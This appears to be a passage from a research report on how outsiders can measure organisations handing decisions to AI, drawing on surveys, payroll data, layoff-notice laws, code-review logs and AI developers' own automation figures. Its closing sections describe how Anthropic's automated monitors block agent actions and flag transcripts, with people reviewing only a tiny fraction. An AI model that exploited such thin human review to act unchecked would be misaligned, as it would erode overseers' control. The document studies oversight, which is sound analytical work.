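The table includes only cases that somebody eventually uncovered, and people remember them because they went badly. Bommasani and colleagues say they concentrated on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This is a good way to learn how earlier rules might have helped, but it also ensures that earlier rules look worthwhile. Casper and colleagues take their examples of tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change from *Merchants of Doubt*, a history of scientific warnings that turned out to be right and the campaigns against them.

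Bommasani and colleagues qualify their comparison by saying that AI companies need not share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and they add three cases in which regulation worked well: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, the United States required belts in new cars in 1968, and by an official estimate they have saved over 8,900 American lives a year in recent decades. However, none of the three cases is an early rule that proved pointless.

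In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness. In 1977 American regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. Congress required a warning label instead, then dropped the requirement in 2000 after researchers found that the effect in rats did not apply to people.

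For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They judged only four to be cases of needless regulation, including swine flu and saccharin. Critics of early action evidently exaggerate how many well-documented examples they have. But the chapter can't show how often early rules are needless, because its list came from cases that people had already argued about, and scientists still disagreed about the risk in some of them.

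Histories can greatly overstate how often automated systems do hidden harm, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that organisations introduce 1,000 automated systems and 50 of them do serious hidden harm. Historians write about 40 of the harmful systems and about two of the 950 harmless ones. A reader of those histories would find harm in 40 of 42 cases, or 95%, when the true rate is 5%. In the timing model, acting now was better than waiting through a two-year lag only if the probability of harm was above about 17%. A reader who relied on the histories would estimate a probability far above that threshold, although the true rate is well below it.

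Selection also distorts estimates of the visibility lag, in both directions. If a bank's staff spot a fault in their software in its first week and correct it, nobody writes a history of it, so famous cases make lags look longer than they usually are. Faults that nobody ever finds are also missing, which makes lags look shorter. The faults in Capture, an earlier accounting system that some Post Office branches used between 1992 and 2000, almost went unfound. Lloyd reports that the advisory firm Kroll found the system likely to be faulty only in 2024, up to 32 years after branches started using it. By then Horizon had given people a reason to look, and in October 2026 the government announced an investigation into other software that the Post Office had used before Horizon.

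For a fair sample, researchers would need to start from a list of cases chosen without knowing how each ended. The list might be every automated decision system that a group of government departments introduced between 2000 and 2010, or every warning about a new technology in a set of journals in one year. For each system, they would record the four dates, the harm (including none), what any rule cost and whether insiders fixed a fault before outsiders heard of it. For each warning, they would record whether anyone acted and whether the danger proved real. They would also have to examine systems that drew no complaints, because a system with undiscovered faults like Horizon's would look the same from outside as a harmless one. That would require internal error logs and legal advice. Departments may have destroyed these records, and researchers, unlike a public inquiry, have no power to demand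 them.

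## Surveys of firms, managers and workers

Surveys can avoid the selection problem in the historical cases, because a statistical office can choose its sample of firms before it knows anything about them. Surveys can also reach ordinary insurers and hospitals. But the answers depend heavily on the question asked. The main official measure of AI use in American firms nearly doubled in late 2025, mostly because the question changed.

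### The Census Bureau's two questions

The US Census Bureau publishes results from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. From September 2023 the survey asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, reports that the share answering yes grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. That implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions" instead, and by the end of the year about 18% of firms said yes.

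An insurer that used AI to settle claims should have said yes to the old question, because settling claims is part of the service it sells. An insurer that used AI only to screen job applicants could truthfully say no. Under the new wording, both should say yes. Allen's figures imply that the share of firms answering yes rose from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing and from about 23% to 33% in professional services. The proportional rise was larger in manufacturing, probably because factories use much of their AI in the office, whereas a law firm's office work is the service it sells.

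Growth explains little of the roughly eight-point rise in AI use between September and December. At the old pace, use would have risen by about one point. Nobody can measure growth's share exactly, partly because a government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November (U.S. Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*).

By late 2025, the official figure was leaving out more than two in five of the firms that the new question counts. It missed these firms because nobody had asked them, not because they had hidden anything. The old question had been in use for over two years, a much longer delay than publication causes. The bureau also asked more detailed questions about AI between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, and it released the answers on 7 May, three months after the last ones came in, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends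 and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The timing model favours waiting when the lag is three months and acting now when it is two years.

Changing a survey question also makes results harder to compare over time. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the broader wording but reports that a Census economist opposed it because the bureau could no longer follow the trend from 2023 to 2025. The new series is still short. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 and reports increases among firms with at least 20 employees.

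### Firms, employees and the people who answer

Allen compares the 18% with two other surveys from November 2025. In one, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. In the other, executives' answers implied that 78% of workers worked at firms that had adopted AI. All three figures could be accurate, because they count different things. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 500 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 92% of the workers work at one that does. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the Census figure mostly describes very small businesses. A regulator concerned about insurance customers would learn more from a figure weighted by customers, which none of these surveys provides.

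The answer also depends on what the respondent knows. In the Census surveys of late 2025, 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the bureau's more detailed questions, which about 117,000 businesses answered. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted replied, however, and the rest may differ from them.

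*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, while workers in 23% of firms used it for their tasks. So in at least 5% of firms, workers used AI even though the firm reported no use in any business function. These figures include only use that the respondent knew about.

Answers to the same questions are some of the best evidence that AI had taken over little work in most firms by early 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 66% said it only helped people with their tasks, and 71% of those that had replaced tasks had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms reported job cuts because of AI. However, firms chose these descriptions themselves. An insurer whose claims handlers approve the system's recommendations without reading the files might well say that AI helps them. Another might say that AI has replaced a task when it has only automated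 typing, which involves no decision.

### Agents in large companies

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey that covers more large companies. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, about five times the Census figure.

At organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously, so its question comes closer to measuring delegation than the Census question does. But an organisation counted even if it was scaling agents in only one function, and across organisations of all sizes, no more than 12% of respondents reported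 scaling them in any given function. An agent may also carry out ten steps and then wait for a person to approve the result.

Only 37% of all respondents said AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025. An investor who judged AI's progress by its effect on profits would have seen little change, even though the share of large companies scaling agents rose by almost half. The agents may have been doing work that had not yet affected profits, or less work than respondents implied, but it isn't possible to tell which from McKinsey's data.

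The sample is another reason for caution. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses online from 97 countries in May and June 2026 and weighted them by each country's contribution to world output, but it gives no response rate. The 40% figure comes from 595 people. In a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about four points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise from 27%. But people interested in AI may have been more willing to take part, and weighting by country doesn't correct for that.

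Many of the respondents were also senior. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 654 were top executives and only 195 had no management role. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, but says researchers still need to test this. Senior people may also know little about daily practice. About one in eight respondents at organisations that used AI couldn't say whether it had changed the size of the workforce over the past year, and workforce size is easier to observe than who approves a decision.

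### What workers don't tell their employers

Managers can't report AI use that their staff conceal. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey to ask about this, covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They included more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*), and 57% of employees admitted that they avoided revealing when they used AI and presented its output as their own (Business Insider).

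Most other surveys on the subject come from companies that sell software or services to employers. Fortune (2025) reported one by the software company WalkMe, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI—but they’ve developed a worse habit*, covered its successor. EMARKETER's *AI at work* summarises a survey by the software company Ivanti, and BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* summarises one by Slingshot. The Slingshot survey had 500 respondents, according to BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears*. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, gives results from the careers site ResumeBuilder.

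| Survey | Respondents | What they admitted, as reported | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Not revealing AI use and presenting its output as their own | 57% | Gillespie and colleagues, Business Insider |
| WalkMe, 2025 | Over 1,000 US workers | Hiding AI use to avoid judgement | 48.8% | Fortune |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 working US adults | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% | Lichtenberg |
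| Ivanti, 2025 | Employees in six countries | Keeping their AI use secret from their employer | 32% | EMARKETER |
| Slingshot | 500 US respondents | Keeping their AI use under wraps | 45% | BetaNews |
| ResumeBuilder, 2026 | Workers worried about layoffs, from a survey of 1,000 US employees | Never telling their manager that AI was doing the work | 62.8% | Caldwell |

Only the Ivanti and ResumeBuilder results describe keeping AI use from an employer or manager. An employee who passes off an AI-written letter to a client as her own may be doing so on her manager's instructions. Many of the older workers in the Slingshot survey hadn't mentioned their AI use because they saw no need to, not because they were hiding it. Some workers may not know they are breaking a rule. Fortune (2026) reports WalkMe's finding that 34% didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved.

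WalkMe's figures suggest that concealment is falling. Lichtenberg reports that the share of respondents who passed off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% a year later. But Fortune had described an almost identical 2025 figure as the share who hid their AI use to avoid judgement, so it isn't clear what respondents had admitted to. WalkMe attributes the fall to workers becoming more comfortable with AI.

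Survey respondents may also conceal their AI use. *Underreporting of AI use* tested this by asking 338 university students about their own use and that of other students. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the economist Alex Imas, who worked on the study, says that about 60% admitted using AI, while their estimate for other students was almost 90%. As KQED points out, the students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated other people's, or both. Employees might answer differently, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on any single figure from self-reports.

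A company that counts everyone with access to an AI tool as a user could also overstate how far its work has changed. In a survey of 918 employed adults by Omni Calculator (2026), 26% said they had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team.

Even an accurate count of secret users wouldn't show whether they delegate work to AI. ResumeBuilder's question comes closer to measuring this because it describes AI as doing the work. But the 62.8% figure covers only workers who were worried about layoffs, and it doesn't show whether they checked the results.

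### Asking managers about decisions

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, asked about decisions more directly. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises its survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The survey covered 15 uses of "algorithmic management", meaning software that fully or partly automates tasks that managers traditionally carried out. These uses included allocating shifts, assigning clients to workers, setting targets and sanctioning poor performance.

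In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one of these tools, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. Firms were generally more cautious about tools that judge people. In Europe, 69% had tools to instruct workers but only 35% had tools to evaluate them, and across all six countries 14% had tools to sanction poor performance.

These figures don't measure rates of delegation, because the definition includes tools that automate only part of a task and tools that collect data on workers without processing it. The software doesn't have to use AI. An electronic time clock could count the same as a system that assigns shifts.

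The OECD's questions about how managers decide are more informative. Some 60% of managers thought the tools improved the quality of their decisions, because they had more information, worked faster and had more autonomy. This is evidence that software had not taken decisions away from them, at least as they saw it. But 28% of managers who used the tools said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% said people couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who approves a shift plan without understanding it isn't exercising oversight as Chan and colleagues define it.

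Nearly 90% of managers said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or consultation with workers, though the OECD says researchers still need to measure how well these work. The results are also getting old, since the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* came out in February 2025, before the growth in agents that McKinsey reported. The OECD planned to repeat its AI surveys of workers and employers in 2026.

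### The question surveys rarely ask

Gillespie and colleagues asked how people and AI should share managers' decisions about matters such as hiring and pay. The most popular answer, chosen by 45%, was 75% human and 25% AI, while only 12% wanted AI to have the larger share or decide alone. These answers show what respondents would accept, but not how their employers made decisions. McKinsey asked whether organisations had determined when a person needs to check AI output. A company could answer yes even if its rule was that nobody needs to check small claims.

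A better question is how many decisions of a particular kind took effect last month without anyone examining the case first. An insurer could answer it for claims below £2,000, and a hospital for scans that its system had marked as normal. The answer would still depend on what the respondent knew. Suppose 20% of firms have handed such decisions to AI, but only half of their respondents know it. The survey would show 10%. If awareness rose to 80% the next year, the figure would rise to 16% even though no firm had changed anything.

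People affected by a decision are often not told about AI's role in it either. Among employees of organisations that used AI, 67% in emerging economies but only 50% in advanced economies told Gillespie and colleagues that people there were informed when AI made or influenced decisions about them.

Researchers could learn more by asking the same question of an executive, a manager and a claims handler at the same insurer. If the executive said that a person examined every claim and the handler said that nobody opened the small ones, the difference would show how far the change had gone unnoticed inside the company. Researchers would need the insurer's permission or an independent way to reach its staff, and staff would need to trust that their employer wouldn't see their answers.

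## Payroll records, layoff notices and company filings

Companies produce some records regardless of what their staff know or would admit about AI in a survey. They keep monthly payroll records and have to warn the authorities before large layoffs, and listed companies file annual reports. Software companies also log every change to their code. Unlike payroll records and code logs, layoff notices and annual reports still depend on what the company chooses to write.

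### The Stanford payroll study

ADP runs payroll for American firms that together employ over 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow a fixed set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They identified most workers' occupations from job titles, then sorted the occupations into five groups using earlier ratings of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks.

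Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10%. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there were therefore 89 at the end, when there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace. The shortfall is

1 − 89/110 = 19%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample rose by about 6%, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread job losses.

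The gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in the most exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before, but firms hired fewer new ones. A job that a company never advertises produces no layoff notice and usually no news story, so outsiders could easily have missed this change without payroll data.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask its Claude models to do. They found that young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mainly had Claude carry out tasks for them, but found no such pattern where people mainly used it for help.

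### Other explanations for the gap

Critics offered other causes as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates. Other researchers point to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners, perhaps because beginners learn less when they rarely sit near colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, then adjusting for each possible cause.

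| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains a little. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that remote work explained much more, but they used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll records. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with ADP's data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of new hires who were young. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work is unlikely to explain all of it.

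Education is a more serious problem for the study. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would have hurt the most exposed occupations because they employ more graduates. But language models may be best at the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

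The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and about 13 of the 30 points they have lost since only reversed that boom. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points, compared with 13 in ADP's records for the same period. In professional, information and financial services, the sector that includes insurers, the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other research that found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

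Even if AI caused the whole gap, graduate unemployment would not necessarily have jumped. Young people who can't find work in customer service may find it in an occupation less exposed to AI, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in ADP's sample fell by only 1.9%. An outsider waiting for unemployment to rise might therefore miss AI's effect on hiring.

The study's latest records end in June 2026, and the researchers announced the results about six weeks later, on 12 August, in *No Widespread Displacement*. They now update their main indicators monthly. But growth in young people's employment fell behind that of older workers in early 2023, about two and a half years before the study's first version came out. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a small gap is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In the timing model, a lag of two and a half years favours acting now.

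Payroll records can't show whether a firm has handed decisions to AI, no matter how long they are collected. An insurer might hire fewer junior claims handlers because its AI system settles small claims alone, or because the system summarises files so well that experienced handlers can manage without juniors. The payroll records would be the same in both cases. ADP also removes firms' identities from the data, so the researchers can't check which firms had adopted AI. An inspector could still use payroll records to help decide which occupations to look at first.

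### What employers tell labour departments

American law requires employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. In March 2025, according to the National Law Review, New York added a checkbox to its notice form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it has to name the technology.

Over the following year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none cited automation as a cause. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which both use AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York's Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). If each company had even a 2% chance of citing automation, the chance that none of 160 would do so is 0.98<sup>160</sup>, or about 4%, so companies evidently almost never cite it.

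Employers blame AI much more readily elsewhere than in New York's layoff notices. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas of 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21% of all the cuts the firm recorded, and up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. These figures cover the whole country and mostly a later period, so they don't prove that New York's filers were hiding anything. A few very large employers could also account for many of the cuts.

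A company may want to tell investors, but not officials or unions, that AI made a layoff possible. Its layoff notices may therefore understate AI's role, its public statements may exaggerate it, or both. Employers may also honestly disagree about what counts as AI contributing to a layoff. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that a checkbox would mean little without clear guidance.

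Many changes never require a layoff notice. In New York, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff, an employer with at least 50 full-time staff must file one if it plans to lay off 250 of them, or at least 25 who make up a third of the staff at one site. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers, 15% of them leave each year, and it replaces none. After two years it has 72 handlers and has laid off nobody. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the shortfall in young people's jobs came from reduced hiring, so most of it would not appear in layoff notices even if every employer filled them in truthfully.

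Other rules ask for more.

| Rule | When employers report | What they must say about AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice, since March 2025 | 90 days before a large layoff | Whether automation contributed, and which technology |
| California layoff notice, from January 2027 | 60 days before a large layoff | How many jobs it replaces, which functions it will automate, and the type of technology |
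| New York AI Labor Information Act, passed by the legislature in June 2026 | By 1 March each year | Its effect on jobs and hours, positions left unfilled, the tasks AI performs and any human oversight |

Layoff notices are unusual because they reach outsiders before the event they describe. New York requires 90 days' notice, according to HR Grapevine's *New York now requires companies to disclose AI-driven layoffs* (2025). But the notice may still come long after the automation began. An insurer may have let its AI system settle claims for a year before deciding that it can manage with fewer handlers.

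California's notice could show more than New York's because it names the functions the employer will automate. The state will also publish quarterly summaries, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026). If an insurer wrote "assessment of small claims", outsiders would learn which work was moving to AI, but not whether a person would approve the results. The rule covers only layoffs that AI causes "in whole or in substantial part", so an employer could avoid it by giving another main reason. The National Law Review article and Mondaq's *California Just Expanded Regulation Of Workplace AI Beyond CCPA ADMT* (2026) give a start date of 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027.

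The New York bill comes closest to requiring employers to report their decisions. It would apply to every listed company operating in the state and to any other business there with more than 50 employees, whether or not they had laid anyone off, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Employers would have to describe what their AI systems do and how people oversee them, and estimate how many positions they had left unfilled because of AI. That estimate would cover the insurer that doesn't replace employees who leave.

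In late August 2026, supporters were still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the AI Labor Information Act (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). If each report required by the bill covers the previous calendar year, the state would learn of a change two to fourteen months after it happened. An insurer could still describe its oversight as "managers supervise the system", which would be hard to disprove. The penalty for not reporting would be at most $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, which is a trivial amount for a large bank.

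### What companies tell investors

Annual reports are public and, unlike ADP's data, name the company. On 22 June 2026 the software company Oracle reported that its workforce had fallen from 162,000 to 141,000 over its financial year. The National Law Review notes that the filing separately discussed the adoption and deployment of AI, and treats this as a sign that companies are starting to connect workforce cuts and AI more directly. But even a filing that attributed every lost job to AI would describe the replacement of workers, and would not have to state which decisions the remaining staff still make.

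Most of the AI passages in the filings that Karasan studied did not describe current use, so how often a company mentions AI is weak evidence for an investor. A specific statement is stronger evidence because someone can later show that it was false. If a company wrote "our system settles claims below £2,000 without human review", it would reveal that it had transferred those decisions from people to the system, whereas a general warning that its AI may make mistakes would not.

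Annual reports can also be slow to reveal a change. Oracle filed its report about three weeks after its financial year ended, so a change from the last month could appear within weeks, but a change from the first month would have waited more than a year.

### What the code records show

Unlike the other records, software companies' own logs can show who approved a decision. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses such logs from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. The logs cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer within a year.

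By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with use. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI. The median pull request also nearly doubled in length, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

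The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an AI review | 19% | 84% |

If 89% of the company's pull requests still had a human reviewer in early 2025, 11 of every 100 had none. By April 2026, the company was producing 310 pull requests in the time it had previously taken to produce 100, and about 99 of those had no human reviewer. The number of changes without a human reviewer had risen about ninefold, while output per developer had only doubled.

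Not all of these count as transferred decisions. The developer who submitted a change may have read it carefully, even if AI wrote it and no colleague looked at it. But late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, much as OpenAI's Codex team had done. Humans also approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have understood the code, and others may have just clicked "approve".

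Outsiders would have had few clues. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed low, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, although their measures could miss slower damage. The number of people contributing code rose by about half, so payroll records might have suggested that the company was growing rather than automating. The company's own target, the number of completed pull requests, did not show that fewer people were checking them.

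Customers see software only when a company releases it, and releases have grown much less than coding. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The most autonomous AI tools raised the number of saved changes to code by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. The paper also found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

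They explain the difference by the human work between writing code and releasing it, and estimate that AI and human effort substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25. A standard formula for combining two kinds of work shows what this means. Let A be the work that AI speeds up and H the human work, both starting at 1 and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½A<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

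If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited A would raise it by no more than 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how an outsider who counts releases could see a small change even when the work inside has changed enormously.

The same result also counts against the idea that companies have handed most decisions to AI. If human work limits releases, people are still doing much of the work. A company that stopped requiring human approval would remove part of that limit, and its releases might rise faster. Outsiders could watch for this, but they would see it only after the company had stopped requiring approval.

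Across 224 organisations, Bodkin and colleagues also measured how often people reviewed pull requests in open-source AI projects, where outsiders can see the reviews. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed from early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The share fell most for people they call "fleet operators", whose work shows more signs of automation. Colleagues reviewed about half of these people's pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30% later.

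*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI in its sample of open-source projects closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This is surprising, since newcomers know the code less well. Company code may be reviewed differently, because paid colleagues often can't ignore a pull request as volunteers can.

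He and his colleagues published their study in July 2026, three months after their data ended and about a year after AI reviews had begun to outnumber human ones at the company. Outsiders learned that a company had made this change, but not which one, because it had shared its logs on condition of anonymity. Its customers still can't tell whether they bought the software in the study.

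## What AI developers report about their own automation

The software company whose logs He and colleagues studied stayed anonymous. Frontier developers publish figures on their automation under their own names, sometimes within weeks of collecting them. But each developer decides what to measure, measures it and chooses what to publish.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built the index.

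1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages.
2. It grouped them into 542 kinds of task, some broad and some narrow.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's scale of automation, from 0 to 5.

Anthropic says AI "collaborates" when a person still directs the work closely (level 3) and "leads" when a person supervises (level 4). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously.

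The definition of "leads" is mostly about workload rather than control, so Claude could lead every task at Anthropic while people kept every final decision. The index might also miss a real transfer of control. If a supervisor starts approving results without reading them, the work records may look the same as before. The 26% total doesn't show which work Claude leads. That matters because choosing what to train affects who controls the company more than watching a training run for errors does.

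The use of Claude as the rater is another weakness, because small errors near the boundary between two levels can change the result a good deal. Suppose Claude really led 20% of the work and collaborated on the other 80%. If the rating model mistook one collaborative task in ten for a led one, and missed one led task in twenty, it would report

0.95 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 27%.

Such errors probably don't explain the whole rise. They could explain part of it if most work moved from level 2 in February to level 3 by August, because more tasks would then have been close enough to level 4 for the rater to misjudge them.

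In a separate study of its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic compared a model's classification of each session with automatic logs. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model classed as creating or modifying code, the logs showed that code had changed. It was harder to check from logs whether Claude or the engineer had led the work.

### What outsiders would have believed each month

Outsiders first saw the index on 17 September. One way to estimate what they had missed is to assume that the share Claude led rose from 1% in February to 26% in August, either by the same number of percentage points each month or at a constant rate of about 72% a month.

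| Month in 2026 | Share led, equal steps | Share led, constant growth | What a reader of publications had |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1% | 1% | No figure for this share |
| March | 5% | 2% | No figure |
| April | 9% | 3% | No figure |
| May | 14% | 5% | No figure, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report |
| June | 18% | 9% | Claude's share of the code, over 80% |
| July | 22% | 15% | The same code share |
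| August | 26% | 26% | The same code share |

A reader who assumed from the lack of a figure that little had changed would have been about right in February but 4 to 13 points too low by May. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had also shown METR a private supplement with some results from the company's monitoring for faster research. Other outsiders now knew that the published case was weak, but they still did not know how much work Claude was leading.

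In June, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code its staff merged in May. A reader who took that figure as Claude's share of research would have overestimated it, because Claude led perhaps 9% to 18% of the research.

The share would have passed 10% in late April on the first path and in late June on the second, so the change had a visibility lag of three to five months. In the timing model, a lag this short favours waiting. But the lag was short only because Anthropic chose to publish, and a reader in August couldn't have known that it would. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to publish these measurements regularly to narrow the gap between what developers and the public know.

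### Shares of code and numbers of agents

Even a simple figure, such as the share of code that AI writes, can change when the press reports it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and an article in The Decoder covered the same June essay, but The Decoder's headline put the share at over 90%.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose a team writes 100 lines of code a day. If Claude adds 400 more, its share is 80%, although the team writes as much as before. If Claude instead writes 80 of the original 100 lines, its share is also 80%, but the team now writes only 20.

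Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The figure is two years old, but Pichai also said who approved the code, which most headlines about AI's share of code leave out.

According to The Next Web, human review has become the main constraint on how fast Anthropic can finish code changes. Suppose an engineer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If Claude cuts the writing to 24 minutes, the total falls from 5 hours to 1.4, and the review's share of it rises from 20% to 71%. The faster AI writes, the more a company can gain by shortening the review, which is where people still exercise control. If AI wrote 80% of the company's code, that figure would be the same before and after the review was shortened.

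Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Its monitoring figures, which Mint also reports, are more informative about control. One automated system checks every action before it takes effect. In August it blocked over 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 a week go to a person.

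So people see about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the second system flags. Staff who assign work to agents presumably read some of that work too, and no company could have people read a billion decisions a month. But these figures show that Anthropic has handed most routine monitoring to software, and neither the index nor the code share would reveal that.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected the company to have an automated research intern by September 2026. Outsiders got a hint of progress in July 2026, when OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. On 6 September, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the milestone, "according to our measurements".

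OpenAI used "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still chose what to research and which findings to follow up, and decided whether to expand, halt or release a system.

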